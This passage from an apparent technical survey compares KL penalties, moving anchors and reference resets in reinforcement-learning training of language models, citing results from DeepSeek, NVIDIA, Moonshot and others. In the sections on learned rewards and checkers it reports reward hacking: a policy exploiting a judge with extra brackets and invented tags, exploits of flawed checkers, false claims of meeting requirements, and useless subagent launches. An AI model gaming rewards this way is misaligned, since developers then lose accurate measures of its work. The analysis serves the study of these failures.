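The arithmetic mixture does so badly at λ = 0.5 because half of it is the current policy. No response can be more than twice as likely under the policy as under the mixture, so the divergence between them can't exceed log 2, however far the policy has moved from the first model. With the geometric mixture, the penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away, but it gives little protection when λ is small. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the tether λβ is 0.001, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the cap on the density ratio is e^1000.

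### EMA anchors for reasoning and search

Zhang and Ba use an EMA anchor to make reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards faster and more stable. The idea comes from deep Q-learning, where a slowly changing copy of the network supplies stable training targets. They modify GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. With an α of 0.01 and an anchor update every ten iterations, the anchor trails the policy by roughly 1,000 iterations. They set β to 0.001.

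They also calculate the penalty differently. Ordinary GRPO estimates the divergence at each position from the one token the policy sampled. Their version computes it exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only the remainder.

The clearest test of the anchor used a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, trained to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2 percent with GRPO, 34.8 percent with the EMA anchor added, and 42.3 percent with both the anchor and the new penalty calculation. About a third of the total gain came from the anchor. An EMA anchor with α = 0.01 also beat a fixed anchor in another comparison that used the new calculation throughout.

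The average accuracy of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 50.3 to 52.8 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. The paper attributes this gain to both changes in its abstract but to the anchor in its discussion of the results, so the gain is weaker evidence about the anchor alone. The model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that the higher accuracy didn't come from a loss of variety.

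For roughly the first thousand iterations, this anchor resembles a fixed one, because the first checkpoint makes up at least 37 percent of its weights. After 5,000 iterations that share is below 1 percent, so almost nothing pulls the policy back to where it started. The benchmark gains show that a looser constraint can help when a program can check the answers, but not whether behavior that drifts during training stays safe.

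The closed-form optimum describes Zhang and Ba's training only approximately, because it assumes a penalty on the KL divergence over whole responses. The exact gradient of that divergence penalizes each token for the divergence that follows it, since an early token affects everything after it. Zhang and Ba's penalty covers only the divergence at the token's own position. They argue that this works better for long reasoning traces with reliable rewards, and they blame the whole-response penalty for the poor result of WARP, an older EMA-anchor method that reached only 10.6 percent on the search tasks.

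### Earlier moving anchors

WARP (2024) combines an EMA anchor with two kinds of weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues first compared anchors on Google's Gemma 7B, using a learned reward model. With the SFT model as a fixed anchor, the reward stalled at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the policy reached a KL divergence of 200 from the SFT model in about 1,000 steps. An EMA anchor at β = 0.1 avoided both problems and gave the best reward for a given divergence from the SFT model. The paper lists α as 0.01 in its general setup and 0.1 for this comparison, so the anchor lagged the policy by at most about 100 steps in runs of up to 9,000.

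The full method trains two policies from the same starting weights, each with its own EMA anchor and prompt order, and then merges their weight changes. These changes are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average would be about 29 percent shorter than either one and would leave the merged model closer to the starting weights. Ramé's team instead used spherical interpolation, which preserves the length and produced higher rewards at a slightly higher divergence.

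The last step moves the merged policy back toward the round's starting point, keeping only 30 percent of the change in weights, and the next round begins from there. Wolf's team later used the same kind of interpolation in iterated RLHF. It is appealing because divergence falls faster than reward. In the quadratic approximation, keeping 30 percent of the change in weights leaves only 9 percent of the divergence.

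After the first round, the interpolation starts from a model other than the SFT model, so it doesn't keep the policy close to the SFT model. If every round moved the merged weights by the same amount in the same direction, each new starting point would be another 30 percent of that amount further from the SFT model, without limit. WARP has an optional final step that interpolates the finished model toward the SFT model, but this happens only once, after training, and the developer chooses its strength.

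Five rounds brought modest improvements. In side-by-side comparisons with the larger Mixtral model, where a "slightly better" answer scores 0.5, the average score was 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three, 0.16 after four and 0.17 after five. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model tracks human preferences accurately only near the SFT model, so its scores become less informative as the rounds continue.

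Interpolating back toward the original weights can also lose more of the new ability than their results suggest. *CFA* (2026) tested this on a navigation task with a two-billion-parameter vision-language model. Interpolation scored more than 15 percentage points below the paper's own method, which penalizes changes in the model's internal representations during training and reached 86.95 percent accuracy. This is one task and one small model, but it means developers can't assume that averaging the weights will keep most of the new ability.

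BOND, the iterated best-of-n method of Sessa and colleagues, draws its training examples from a moving anchor. At each step of the practical version, the anchor generates two responses to a prompt and the policy generates one. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses and receives a negative reward if its own response scores below both. Since the reward depends only on this comparison, the policy needs better responses to avoid the negative reward as the anchor improves. This keeps the training signal from running out, as it would with a fixed anchor.

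On Gemma 7B, Sessa's team compared an EMA anchor with α = 0.02, which trails the policy by about 50 steps, with an anchor they replaced outright every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but the policy diverged significantly less from the SFT model with the EMA anchor. Gradual updates therefore have a benefit that the anchor's average age doesn't explain.

Nothing in BOND pulls the policy toward the SFT model. Its optional extra KL penalty is also measured against the moving anchor, so it only slows the drift. The measured divergence from the SFT model rose linearly during training, as theory predicts. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N from its source, and each exact best-of-two round doubles N, so after the first few rounds every round adds about 0.69 nats. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a regularization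 strength in advance, but the total drift then depends on when developers stop the run.

### A fixed share in preference games

Unlike these methods, Nash-MD keeps the policy tied to a fixed model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model that estimates how often people would prefer one response to another. They seek a Nash equilibrium with a KL penalty toward the fixed model. One reason they give for the penalty is to stay close to "a known safe policy", which is the purpose that quantilization requires.

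With step size η and penalty strength τ, each step forms a geometric mixture and tilts it toward responses that beat the mixture:

mixture ∝ π₀^(ητ) π^(1−ητ),

π_new ∝ mixture × exp(η P(y)),

where P(y) is the probability that people prefer response y to one from the mixture. In the earlier notation, λ = ητ and β = 1/η, so the tether λβ is exactly τ. A policy that no longer changes satisfies π ∝ π₀ exp(P(y)/τ).

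The proof of convergence uses a shrinking step size, η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at step t. The first model's share in the mixture is then 2/(t + 2), which falls to 2 percent by step 98. The effective β grows at the same rate as the share shrinks, so the product of the two stays at τ. The tether depends on this product, so the share alone can be misleading. The divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound takes about 8,000 steps to fall to 0.1 nats.

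The version for language models is simpler: it penalizes drift from the fixed SFT model, with coefficient τ, and uses the mixture only as the opponent. On a summarization task judged by a large PaLM 2 model, a policy whose opponent had a 12.5 percent share of the SFT model beat a policy trained against itself in 59 percent of comparisons, and one trained against the SFT model alone in 84 percent. All three policies had the same KL anchor, so this is evidence about which opponent is best, not which reference. Both versions of Nash-MD pull the policy toward the first checkpoint for the whole run.

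### Moving the policy back instead

Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced Elastic Reset in 2023. It keeps a moving average of the policy but, as Zhang and Ba note, doesn't use it as the reference. Instead, it periodically resets the policy to the average, then resets the average to the initial model. These resets pull the policy back toward the initial model without requiring a KL penalty.

The strength of the pull toward the initial model depends on the time between resets. After T steps, the initial model still makes up a share (1 − α)^T of the average, and the next reset carries that share into the policy. Suppose α = 0.01 and training moves the policy away from the initial model at a constant speed. With a reset every 100 steps, the share is 37 percent, and the policy's distance from the initial model levels off at 100 steps' worth of movement just after each reset and 200 just before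 the next. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the share is only 0.004 percent, and the distance just after a reset would level off at about 20 million steps' worth of movement, far beyond the length of any real run.

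## Resetting the reference during reinforcement learning for reasoning

Several developers of reasoning models do the opposite of Elastic Reset. At intervals during a single run, they replace the reference with a copy of the current policy and leave the policy itself unchanged.

### DeepSeek-R1's schedule

The best-known example is R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning and trained it with rewards for correct final answers and for the required format. It ran GRPO for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The pretrained model was therefore the reference for less than 4 percent of the run.

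Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and one round of generation supplied enough responses for 16 steps. The sampling policy thus changed 25 times for every change of the reference. DeepSeek replaced the reference because the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

The KL coefficient β is only 0.001, so the resets can hardly change the optimal policy. GRPO rescales the rewards for each question to a standard deviation of 1, so a divergence of 100 nats from the reference lowers the objective by only 0.1. Even a single stage, trained to its exact optimum, would allow almost any change to the policy. If the resets helped, they did so by changing the path of training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but DeepSeek reports no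 run without resets for comparison.

The second model, R1, began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples. Its first reinforcement learning stage used the same coefficient and the same 400-step schedule. DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter to 10, so a token could become 11 times as likely as under the sampling policy before clipping began. The usual limit is 1.2 times. Lower values cut off the gradient for too many tokens.

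After another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, DeepSeek ran a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. DeepSeek kept most of the first stage's settings. If these included the reset schedule, the reference changed at step 1,600, during the period when the reward was easiest to exploit. DeepSeek guarded against exploitation by keeping that period short, and relied little on the KL penalty.

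### NVIDIA's prolonged training

DeepSeek resets the reference on a fixed schedule, while NVIDIA's researchers reset it when progress stops. In *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. All rewards came from programs that check answers.

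Other teams had dropped the KL penalty by then, but NVIDIA's team kept it, at β = 0.0001, because their model could already write coherent reasoning before reinforcement learning began and they wanted to preserve variety in its outputs. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across possible outputs) fell sharply early in training. This was a problem because GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the sampled answers earn the same reward.

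They found that as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. To fix this, they did a hard reset, copying a recent policy into the reference and clearing the optimizer's state (its running averages of past gradients).

It is odd that so small a coefficient could dominate anything, since 1,000 nats of divergence would cost only 0.1. The explanation may lie in how GRPO estimates the divergence. For a sampled token whose probability under the reference is ρ times its probability under the policy, the estimate is

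ρ − log ρ − 1.

On average this estimate equals the true divergence, but its value on a single token can be huge. Suppose the policy samples a token to which it assigns a probability of 0.00001 and the reference assigns 0.22. Then ρ is 22,000, and the penalty on that one token is 2.2, more than the reward for a correct answer. NVIDIA's team sampled at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but they don't report whether such tokens caused their problem. A reset brings every ratio back to 1 and every estimate to zero.

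The training went through eight runs:

| Run | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens; validation scores fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset, otherwise the same setup; scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction following; ended when responses suddenly grew longer because the model kept repeating its answer |
| 4–5 | Added a penalty for responses that fail to end properly; gains levelled off |
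| 6–7 | Two hard resets, and 32 responses per question instead of 16 |
| 8 | Limit raised to about 16,000 tokens, and 16 responses per question again |

The finished model beat the original by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding, 55 on logic puzzles and 25 on science questions. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, since the original had often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

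The cleanest evidence for resets comes from the change from Run 1 to Run 2. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems fell sharply, whereas training with the same settings after a hard reset kept improving. But the hard reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so it's unclear which mattered. The later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses. The validation scores used to make these decisions came partly from the benchmarks in the final evaluation, which may inflate the results slightly.

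### How the best answer can disappear

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets in the same paper as their argument about reaching maximum reward under a strong penalty. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of samples it needs to produce a top-scoring answer, so a lower number is better. If a model gives such an answer to a prompt with probability p, the number for that prompt is 1/p.

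Reinforcement learning draws its samples from the policy in training, so the policy has to keep good coverage as it changes. One might expect this to happen automatically, because training raises the probability of high-reward answers. A small example shows how it can fail. Let a policy have one adjustable score for each response and convert the scores to probabilities in the usual way. A step of plain policy gradient changes the score of response y by

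learning rate × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

The factor π(y) favors responses that are already common. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, a nearly perfect answer earns 0.99 and has a probability of 1/2, and the remaining probability is split among a million worthless responses. At the first step, the score of the nearly perfect answer rises almost three times as fast as that of the best one. The nearly perfect answer gains most of the probability that the worthless responses lose, and some of the best answer's probability as well. By the time the average reward has risen from 0.66 to 0.97, the best answer's probability has fallen from 17 percent to 1.3 percent.

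From then on, the training signal almost vanishes. The best answer is rare, so its score hardly moves, and the reward is already near its maximum, which leaves little to gain. With no KL penalty, the probability of the best answer falls below one in 10^50 before it begins to recover. A KL penalty toward the first model helps, but only late in training. At β = 0.01, the probability still falls to a few in a million, and recovery takes tens of millions of updates at a learning rate of 0.2. The exact optimum at this β gives the best answer 48 percent of the time.

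Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that no choice of β prevents it. For any small shortfall ε, they construct a problem with a single prompt on which the initial model gives the best answer with probability at least 1/6. If plain policy gradient eventually comes within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, it must first pass through a policy whose coverage number is exponentially large in 1/√ε. The number of steps grows at least in proportion to that coverage number. They assume exact gradients, so larger batches wouldn't help.

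The penalty fails because the policy can approach the maximum reward only when the penalty is weak. In the example, 16 percent of the output is still worthless at the optimum for β = 1. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the probability of the best answer is almost zero.

This is a worst-case result about constructed problems with one score per response. Because the construction is so simple, the paper argues that the same thing should happen in real training. That is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

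### Approximate policy mirror descent

Their solution is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference. Approximate policy mirror descent repeats two steps. It sets the reference to the current policy, and then it trains until the new policy is close to the optimum for that reference. In their version of PPO, each round works as follows:

1. Copy the current policy. The copy serves as both reference and sampling policy.
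2. Sample a batch of responses from the copy and score them.
3. Take many gradient steps on that batch to raise the reward minus β times the divergence from the copy. Weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy.
4. Start again from the result.

If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is the optimum of a single run at β/k, and the best answer's share can only rise from round to round. In the example with β = 1, the share is 21 percent after one round, 26 percent after five and 48 percent after a hundred. A single run at β = 0.01 would eventually reach the same policy as the hundred rounds, but the best answer's share would first fall to one in a million.

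The proof for exact rounds is short. Take one prompt, and let π* be the first model restricted to its top-scoring answers, with J* as their reward and J(π) as the average reward of a policy π. The formula for the optimum gives

log(πₜ₊₁/πₜ) = r/β − log Zₜ.

Averaging over π* shows that its divergence from the policy falls in round t by J*/β − log Zₜ. Now β log Zₜ is the best value of that round's objective, which is the new policy's reward minus a penalty, so it can't exceed J(πₜ₊₁). The fall is therefore at least (J* − J(πₜ₊₁))/β. The divergence starts at log(1/p) and can't go below zero. Since the reward never falls from one round to the next, adding up T rounds gives

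J* − J(π_T) ≤ β log(1/p)/T.

Averaged over prompts, log(1/p) is at most the logarithm of the coverage number. The first model's coverage therefore matters only through its logarithm, and the only drawback of a stronger penalty is that it requires proportionally more rounds.

Real rounds stop short of their optimum, and their errors can compound. The main theorem allows for this. Let C be the first model's coverage number. If the policy after each of T rounds has a divergence of at most

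1/(64 C T² log(eT))

from that round's exact optimum, the final shortfall is at most β log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a top-scoring answer at least half as often as the first model did.

With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the reward ends within 0.025 of the maximum, and the coverage guarantee holds for at least 79 percent of prompts. But the permitted error is about 0.00000005 nats per round. Huang and colleagues show that their algorithms can achieve this accuracy with a manageable number of samples and steps, but only for a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features of the response, and only when the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. They also treat each response as a single unit and leave out tasks with many rounds of interaction.

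Common practice differs from the theory. Many recipes take one to four gradient steps per batch, and many omit the penalty or treat it like a penalty toward a fixed model. DeepSeek's 400 steps between resets are closer to the theory, but its β is about a thousand times smaller than the values that make the rounds easy to solve. The analysis therefore supports resets with a strong penalty more than it supports resets with a β of 0.001.

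In this algorithm, the same policy is used for sampling and as the reference, but the two uses serve different purposes. A variant that samples fresh responses before every gradient step no longer needs the weights in step 3, but it still needs the penalty toward the policy from the start of the round, which keeps the current policy in a region where the gradient points in a useful direction. This analysis uses clipping to limit how much a single response can affect the estimate, not as a substitute for the penalty. With clipping, the required batch size doesn't depend on how extreme the probability ratios become.

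### The Kimi objective

Some recipes reset the reference without mentioning a reference at all. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model with an objective it had introduced for the earlier Kimi K1.5. As the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it, the previous policy π_old generates several responses to a problem, and training minimizes the average of

(r(y) − r̄ − τ log(π(y)/π_old(y)))²,

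where r̄ is the mean reward of those responses and τ is a positive constant.

There is no KL term, but the loss rests on the same formula as DPO's implicit reward. With π_old as the reference, τ as the coefficient and the constant written out, it is

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_old(y)) + τ log Z.

If r̄ equalled τ log Z, the optimal policy would make every squared term zero. The loss therefore fits the policy's log ratios to the rewards, with the ratios always taken relative to the model that produced the latest responses. Huang and colleagues interpret this as resetting the reference in every iteration and prove that a close variant of the method preserves coverage, again for the simplified model.

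The mean reward is only an approximation to τ log Z, and always too low unless all rewards are equal. If half the responses earn 1 and the rest 0, the mean is 0.5, while τ log Z is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.93 at τ = 0.1. The error has a definite effect. The loss splits into a term that measures the distance from the correct log ratios and an extra term,

τ² KL(π_old ‖ π)²,

which pulls the policy back toward the previous one. Even a perfect optimizer would then stop short of the intended optimum. A larger τ makes this bias smaller relative to the update, so the proof for this method needs stronger regularization and more rounds than the PPO version.

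Losses with nearly the same form can thus anchor a policy to different models. A\*-PO and SPO use nearly the same squared loss as Kimi's method, but they keep the original model in the denominator. Their policies therefore remain tied to a fixed reference, with the coverage problem that this brings. Kimi's method replaces the model in the denominator at each iteration, so this part of its loss no longer refers to the original model after the first iteration.

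### Resets when the reward is learned

The work discussed so far treats the reward as correct. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets help when the reward is a flawed stand-in for what people want, which is the case that matters for quantilization. They trained small models to summarize Reddit posts. An eight-billion-parameter reward model served as the true judge and labeled comparisons, and they fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models with a variant of GRPO, replacing the reference checkpoint every 200 steps in the runs with resets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred a policy's summary to the reference summary.

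| Model | After SFT | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Three of the four GRPO models improved by 8 to 16 points. The strongest one didn't improve, and DPO gained little or nothing.

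Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. For the Pythia models, the team tried β between 0.03 and 0.10 with a fixed reference and between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. On the one-billion-parameter model, no fixed-reference β matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in stage i, although it has the same theoretical optimum as resetting at every stage. The schedule did beat a constant β, so part of the benefit comes from loosening the penalty over time.

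A fixed-reference run at β = 0.06 and a run with resets at β = 0.3 should have about the same optimum after 1,200 steps. By then both had earned similar rewards from the learned reward model, as the theory predicts, but the judge rated the run with resets much higher. Coverage collapse can't easily explain this difference, because it would limit the reward that the policy trains on, and that reward was nearly equal in the two runs. The two policies had found different ways to earn it, and the run with resets had found the better one.

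### Flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues think resets steer training toward flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly change the reward. They argue that a policy at a flat optimum tends to produce responses whose scores also change little when the response changes a little. If the true reward varies smoothly, a big jump in the learned score between two similar responses must be an error. They conclude that a policy at a flat optimum encounters fewer such errors.

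They give the last step a number. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most a, the learned scores differ by more than K, and K is greater than a. Let P be the share of response pairs from the policy that fit this description. The reward model's prediction loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(a))² P,

where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, a = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, this is about 0.013 nats.

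In the Pythia experiment, the gradient's size jumped after every reset and shrank again once the reward had levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss fell with it, so each new stage began from a policy whose outputs the reward model could score more accurately. This flattening happens late in a stage, which fits the finding that longer stages worked better. A developer who resets as soon as the reward stalls, as NVIDIA's team did, might therefore miss much of the benefit. The Pythia team suggests that resets did little for DPO because it has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

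The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds Gaussian noise to a mean. Neither holds for language models, and it isn't obvious which measure of distance between texts would make the true reward smooth. The argument also covers only errors that form sharp peaks. A reward model that prefers confident answers everywhere has a broad, flat error, and a method that seeks flat regions could lead the policy to it. The authors acknowledge this risk, though they didn't observe it.

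If flatness is what matters, developers can optimize for it directly. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective, and it needs no reference model. The program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes it again on the same responses and uses the difference. The team compared this method with resets on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The results are again win rates in percent.

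| Size | No penalty | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Resets no longer have a large advantage. Compared with the fixed reference, they scored half a point higher on the smallest model, half a point lower on the next and more than three points lower on the largest. The team repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new SFT and reward models. Resets scored 2.8 points lower than the fixed reference in one repetition and 3.9 points higher in the other. They did best with the most accurate reward model. If resets protected against reward hacking, they should help most with the least accurate reward model, so these results count against relying on them for safety, regardless of their effect on summaries.

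Gradient regularization worked better with weak reward models. In another test, a small language model judged answers to grade-school math problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended with a true accuracy of 1.9 percent. A fixed KL penalty raised this to 55.5 percent, and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8 percent. In the same setup with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the unregularized model learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented tags.

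### Good answers and distance from the first model

In theory, resets preserve the first model's ability to produce top-scoring answers, but a safety argument also needs a limit on how much more likely any other answer can become. If each round is solved exactly, that limit exists and is tighter than the ever-growing reward tilt suggests. After t rounds, the density ratio to the first model is exp(t r(y)/β) / Zₜ, where Zₜ normalizes the total tilt. If the first model gives a top-scoring answer with probability p, those answers contribute p exp(t r_max/β) to Zₜ, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/p, however many resets there are. In the limit, the policy is the first model restricted to its top-scoring answers, which is a quantilizer with q = p. For example, if a sixth of the first model's answers to a math problem are correct and all correct answers earn the same reward, no answer ever becomes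 more than six times as likely.

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, but here the reward function determines the corresponding fraction, p. If one response in a million exploits a flaw in the checker to score higher than any legitimate answer, then p is one in a million and the cap is a million. The exploit then counts as the "optimal" answer, and the theorem guarantees that training will not lose it.

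For approximate rounds, Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of top-scoring answers and no upper limit on anything else. Their tolerance is a KL divergence, which does not limit density ratios. In the numerical example, raising a response's probability from 10^−30 to 10^−10 in one round would use only a tenth of the tolerance, although the response becomes 10^20 times as likely. Its probability would still be negligible, so a run that met the tolerance would be fairly safe from such increases, but no one has shown that a real run comes close to meeting it. Within each round, the proof for the PPO version does cap the ratio between the policy and the latest reference at e^8, or about 3,000, but over ten rounds these caps multiply to about 10^35.

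Stopping early gives more protection than the theorem does. Suppose a sixth of the first model's answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, one in a million is an exploit that earns 2, and the rest earn 0. If each round is optimized exactly with β = 1, correct answers make up 97 percent of the output after five rounds and the exploit makes up 0.09 percent. The exploit's share rises to 12 percent after ten rounds and 99.97 percent after twenty. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* adds a permanent penalty toward the first model to the penalty toward the latest policy. In this example, a permanent penalty with a coefficient of 0.2 would hold the policy at the five-round mixture however long training continued.

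The number of resets is therefore a safety setting, but the choices in published recipes are based on other considerations. In DeepSeek's recipe, the number depends on the length of the run. NVIDIA's team reset the reference when validation scores stalled or fell. If the validation tasks use the same flawed checker as the training tasks, a policy that increasingly exploits the checker will appear to be improving.

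## Training without a reference model

Frequent resets and a small β leave the policy only weakly tied to the first model. Many recipes for reasoning models go further and remove the reference model from the objective. Their developers still limit how far an update can move the policy, but they measure that movement from the sampling policy, the recent copy that generated the current batch.

### Why developers drop the penalty

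In RLHF, the KL penalty kept policies near the responses on which a learned reward model was reliable. A verifiable reward based on an answer key doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. Lambert attributes the penalty's shrinking role to verifiable rewards being much harder to over-optimize than reward models.

This reasoning fits mathematics well, but it applies to only part of what developers now train on. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot also trained K2 on creative writing and open-ended questions, where the model ranked its own responses using written rubrics. Even for instructions with checkable requirements, Moonshot added a separate check for responses in which the model falsely claimed to have met them. A later Moonshot model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), learned to divide work among subagents. Rewarding the model for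 launching subagents can encourage it to launch many that do nothing useful, so Moonshot also rewarded it for finishing the assigned subtasks.

Long reasoning gives developers another reason to drop the reference model. Before this training, a model seldom writes thousands of tokens of trial, error and checking, so learning to do so requires a large change. The standard objective also sums the divergence over the whole response. If the policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.02 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens accumulates 200 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is then 10, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 requires a β of 0.0005, which hardly constrains any single token.

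The reference model also takes up memory. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so a second copy at two bytes per parameter needs about two terabytes. That copy has to process every response. Comparing the policy with the sampling policy needs no extra model, because the generation software can record each token's probability as it samples.

Developers who drop the KL penalty to save memory can still measure drift occasionally on a few hundred responses. In the OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows, β is zero, but the program logs the divergence from the starting model. Over about a million episodes, the divergence rises along with the reward and then fluctuates, a pattern he considers healthy. A developer can use the log to spot a problem, but the objective doesn't penalize the divergence.

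### The published recipes

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, has no KL term. It also lets a token become 1.28 times as likely as under the sampling policy before clipping starts, up from the usual 1.2. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team of what such training changes in a model, reports both details.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek kept the penalty toward a reference model but varied its strength by domain, having found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. It trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, using rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and a learned reward model for general tasks. A strong penalty would make most sense where the reward is learned, but DeepSeek describes its choice only for mathematics.

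Two 2026 recipes for agents removed the penalty everywhere. GLM-5's developers did so to speed up improvement, according to Lambert. TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, is more informative because its developers, including Lambert, measured the trade-off. A small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

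Drift from the sampling policy caused instability that grew in tasks of more than ten turns and was absent in tasks of fewer than five. In long tasks, part of a trajectory may come from an outdated copy of the policy.

Lambert says that Moonshot's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, while Huang and colleagues analyze the Kimi loss as a regularized method. The technical reports support both descriptions, because Lambert and Huang's group use "reference" differently. K2's loss regularizes toward the previous policy with a coefficient τ, and K2.5's new loss does the same separately for each token. Neither loss includes the SFT model or any other fixed model. Apart from the previous policy, K2's only anchor is a set of hand-picked examples, which it trains on with an additional loss.

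The evidence for K3 is Lambert's lecture. Kimi's launch announcement (2026) describes the architecture and benchmark results but not the reinforcement learning objective. It also ranks K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the objectives for those models, so the public record doesn't show whether the most capable systems were trained with a reference model.

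### When the penalty is faulty

Some of the evidence against the KL penalty may come from incorrect implementations of it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce a biased gradient, and that several popular training libraries have this problem.

An example is the estimate that GRPO adds to the loss for each token, ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is again the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Its gradient is

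(1 − ρ) ∇log π.

The correct gradient for the divergence at that token has a different weight:

−log ρ ∇log π = log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

If training has made a token 10,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, then ρ = 0.0001. The correct weight is 9.2, but GRPO's weight is just below 1. For a token only 100 times as likely, the weights are 4.6 and 0.99. GRPO therefore resists both increases almost equally, although the safety argument depends most on resisting the larger one. GRPO's gradient, averaged over the policy's own tokens, is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This divergence mainly penalizes the policy for losing tokens that the reference favors.

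For tokens that have become much less likely, ρ can be enormous, and so can GRPO's weight. DeepSeek found that this produced noisy updates and unstable training. In V3.2 it multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the policy's probability to the sampling policy's, and lets the gradient pass through that ratio as well. Apart from the ratio itself, the weight then becomes

(ρ − log ρ − 1) + (1 − ρ) = −log ρ,

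which is the correct one.

Shah and colleagues compared four ways of including the KL penalty, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives the right gradient for whole responses, and training was stable. Putting the same log ratio in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty adds only noise, and some runs became unstable. A developer could report a sizeable β for such a run even though the penalty wasn't keeping the model close to the reference. GRPO's estimate is biased, but training was stable with it in the loss and collapsed with it in the reward.

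The unbiased penalty also gave better results on mathematics and other tasks. In asynchronous training, where responses come from outdated copies of the policy, a KL penalty could make learning more stable. These experiments used small models, and TMax shows that a developer may still prefer the higher reward of training without a penalty. But a failed run with a biased penalty is weak evidence that a reference model is useless.

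### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Recipes without a reference model mostly rely on clipping or masking. PPO clips according to the probability ratio between the policy and the sampling policy. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), another 2026 method that Lambert describes, instead estimates the divergence between the two policies at each token and discards the token's gradient if the divergence is too large. It uses binary total variation, which treats every token other than the sampled one as a single alternative. For a sampled token y, this is simply

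|π(y) − π_old(y)|,

where π_old is the sampling policy.

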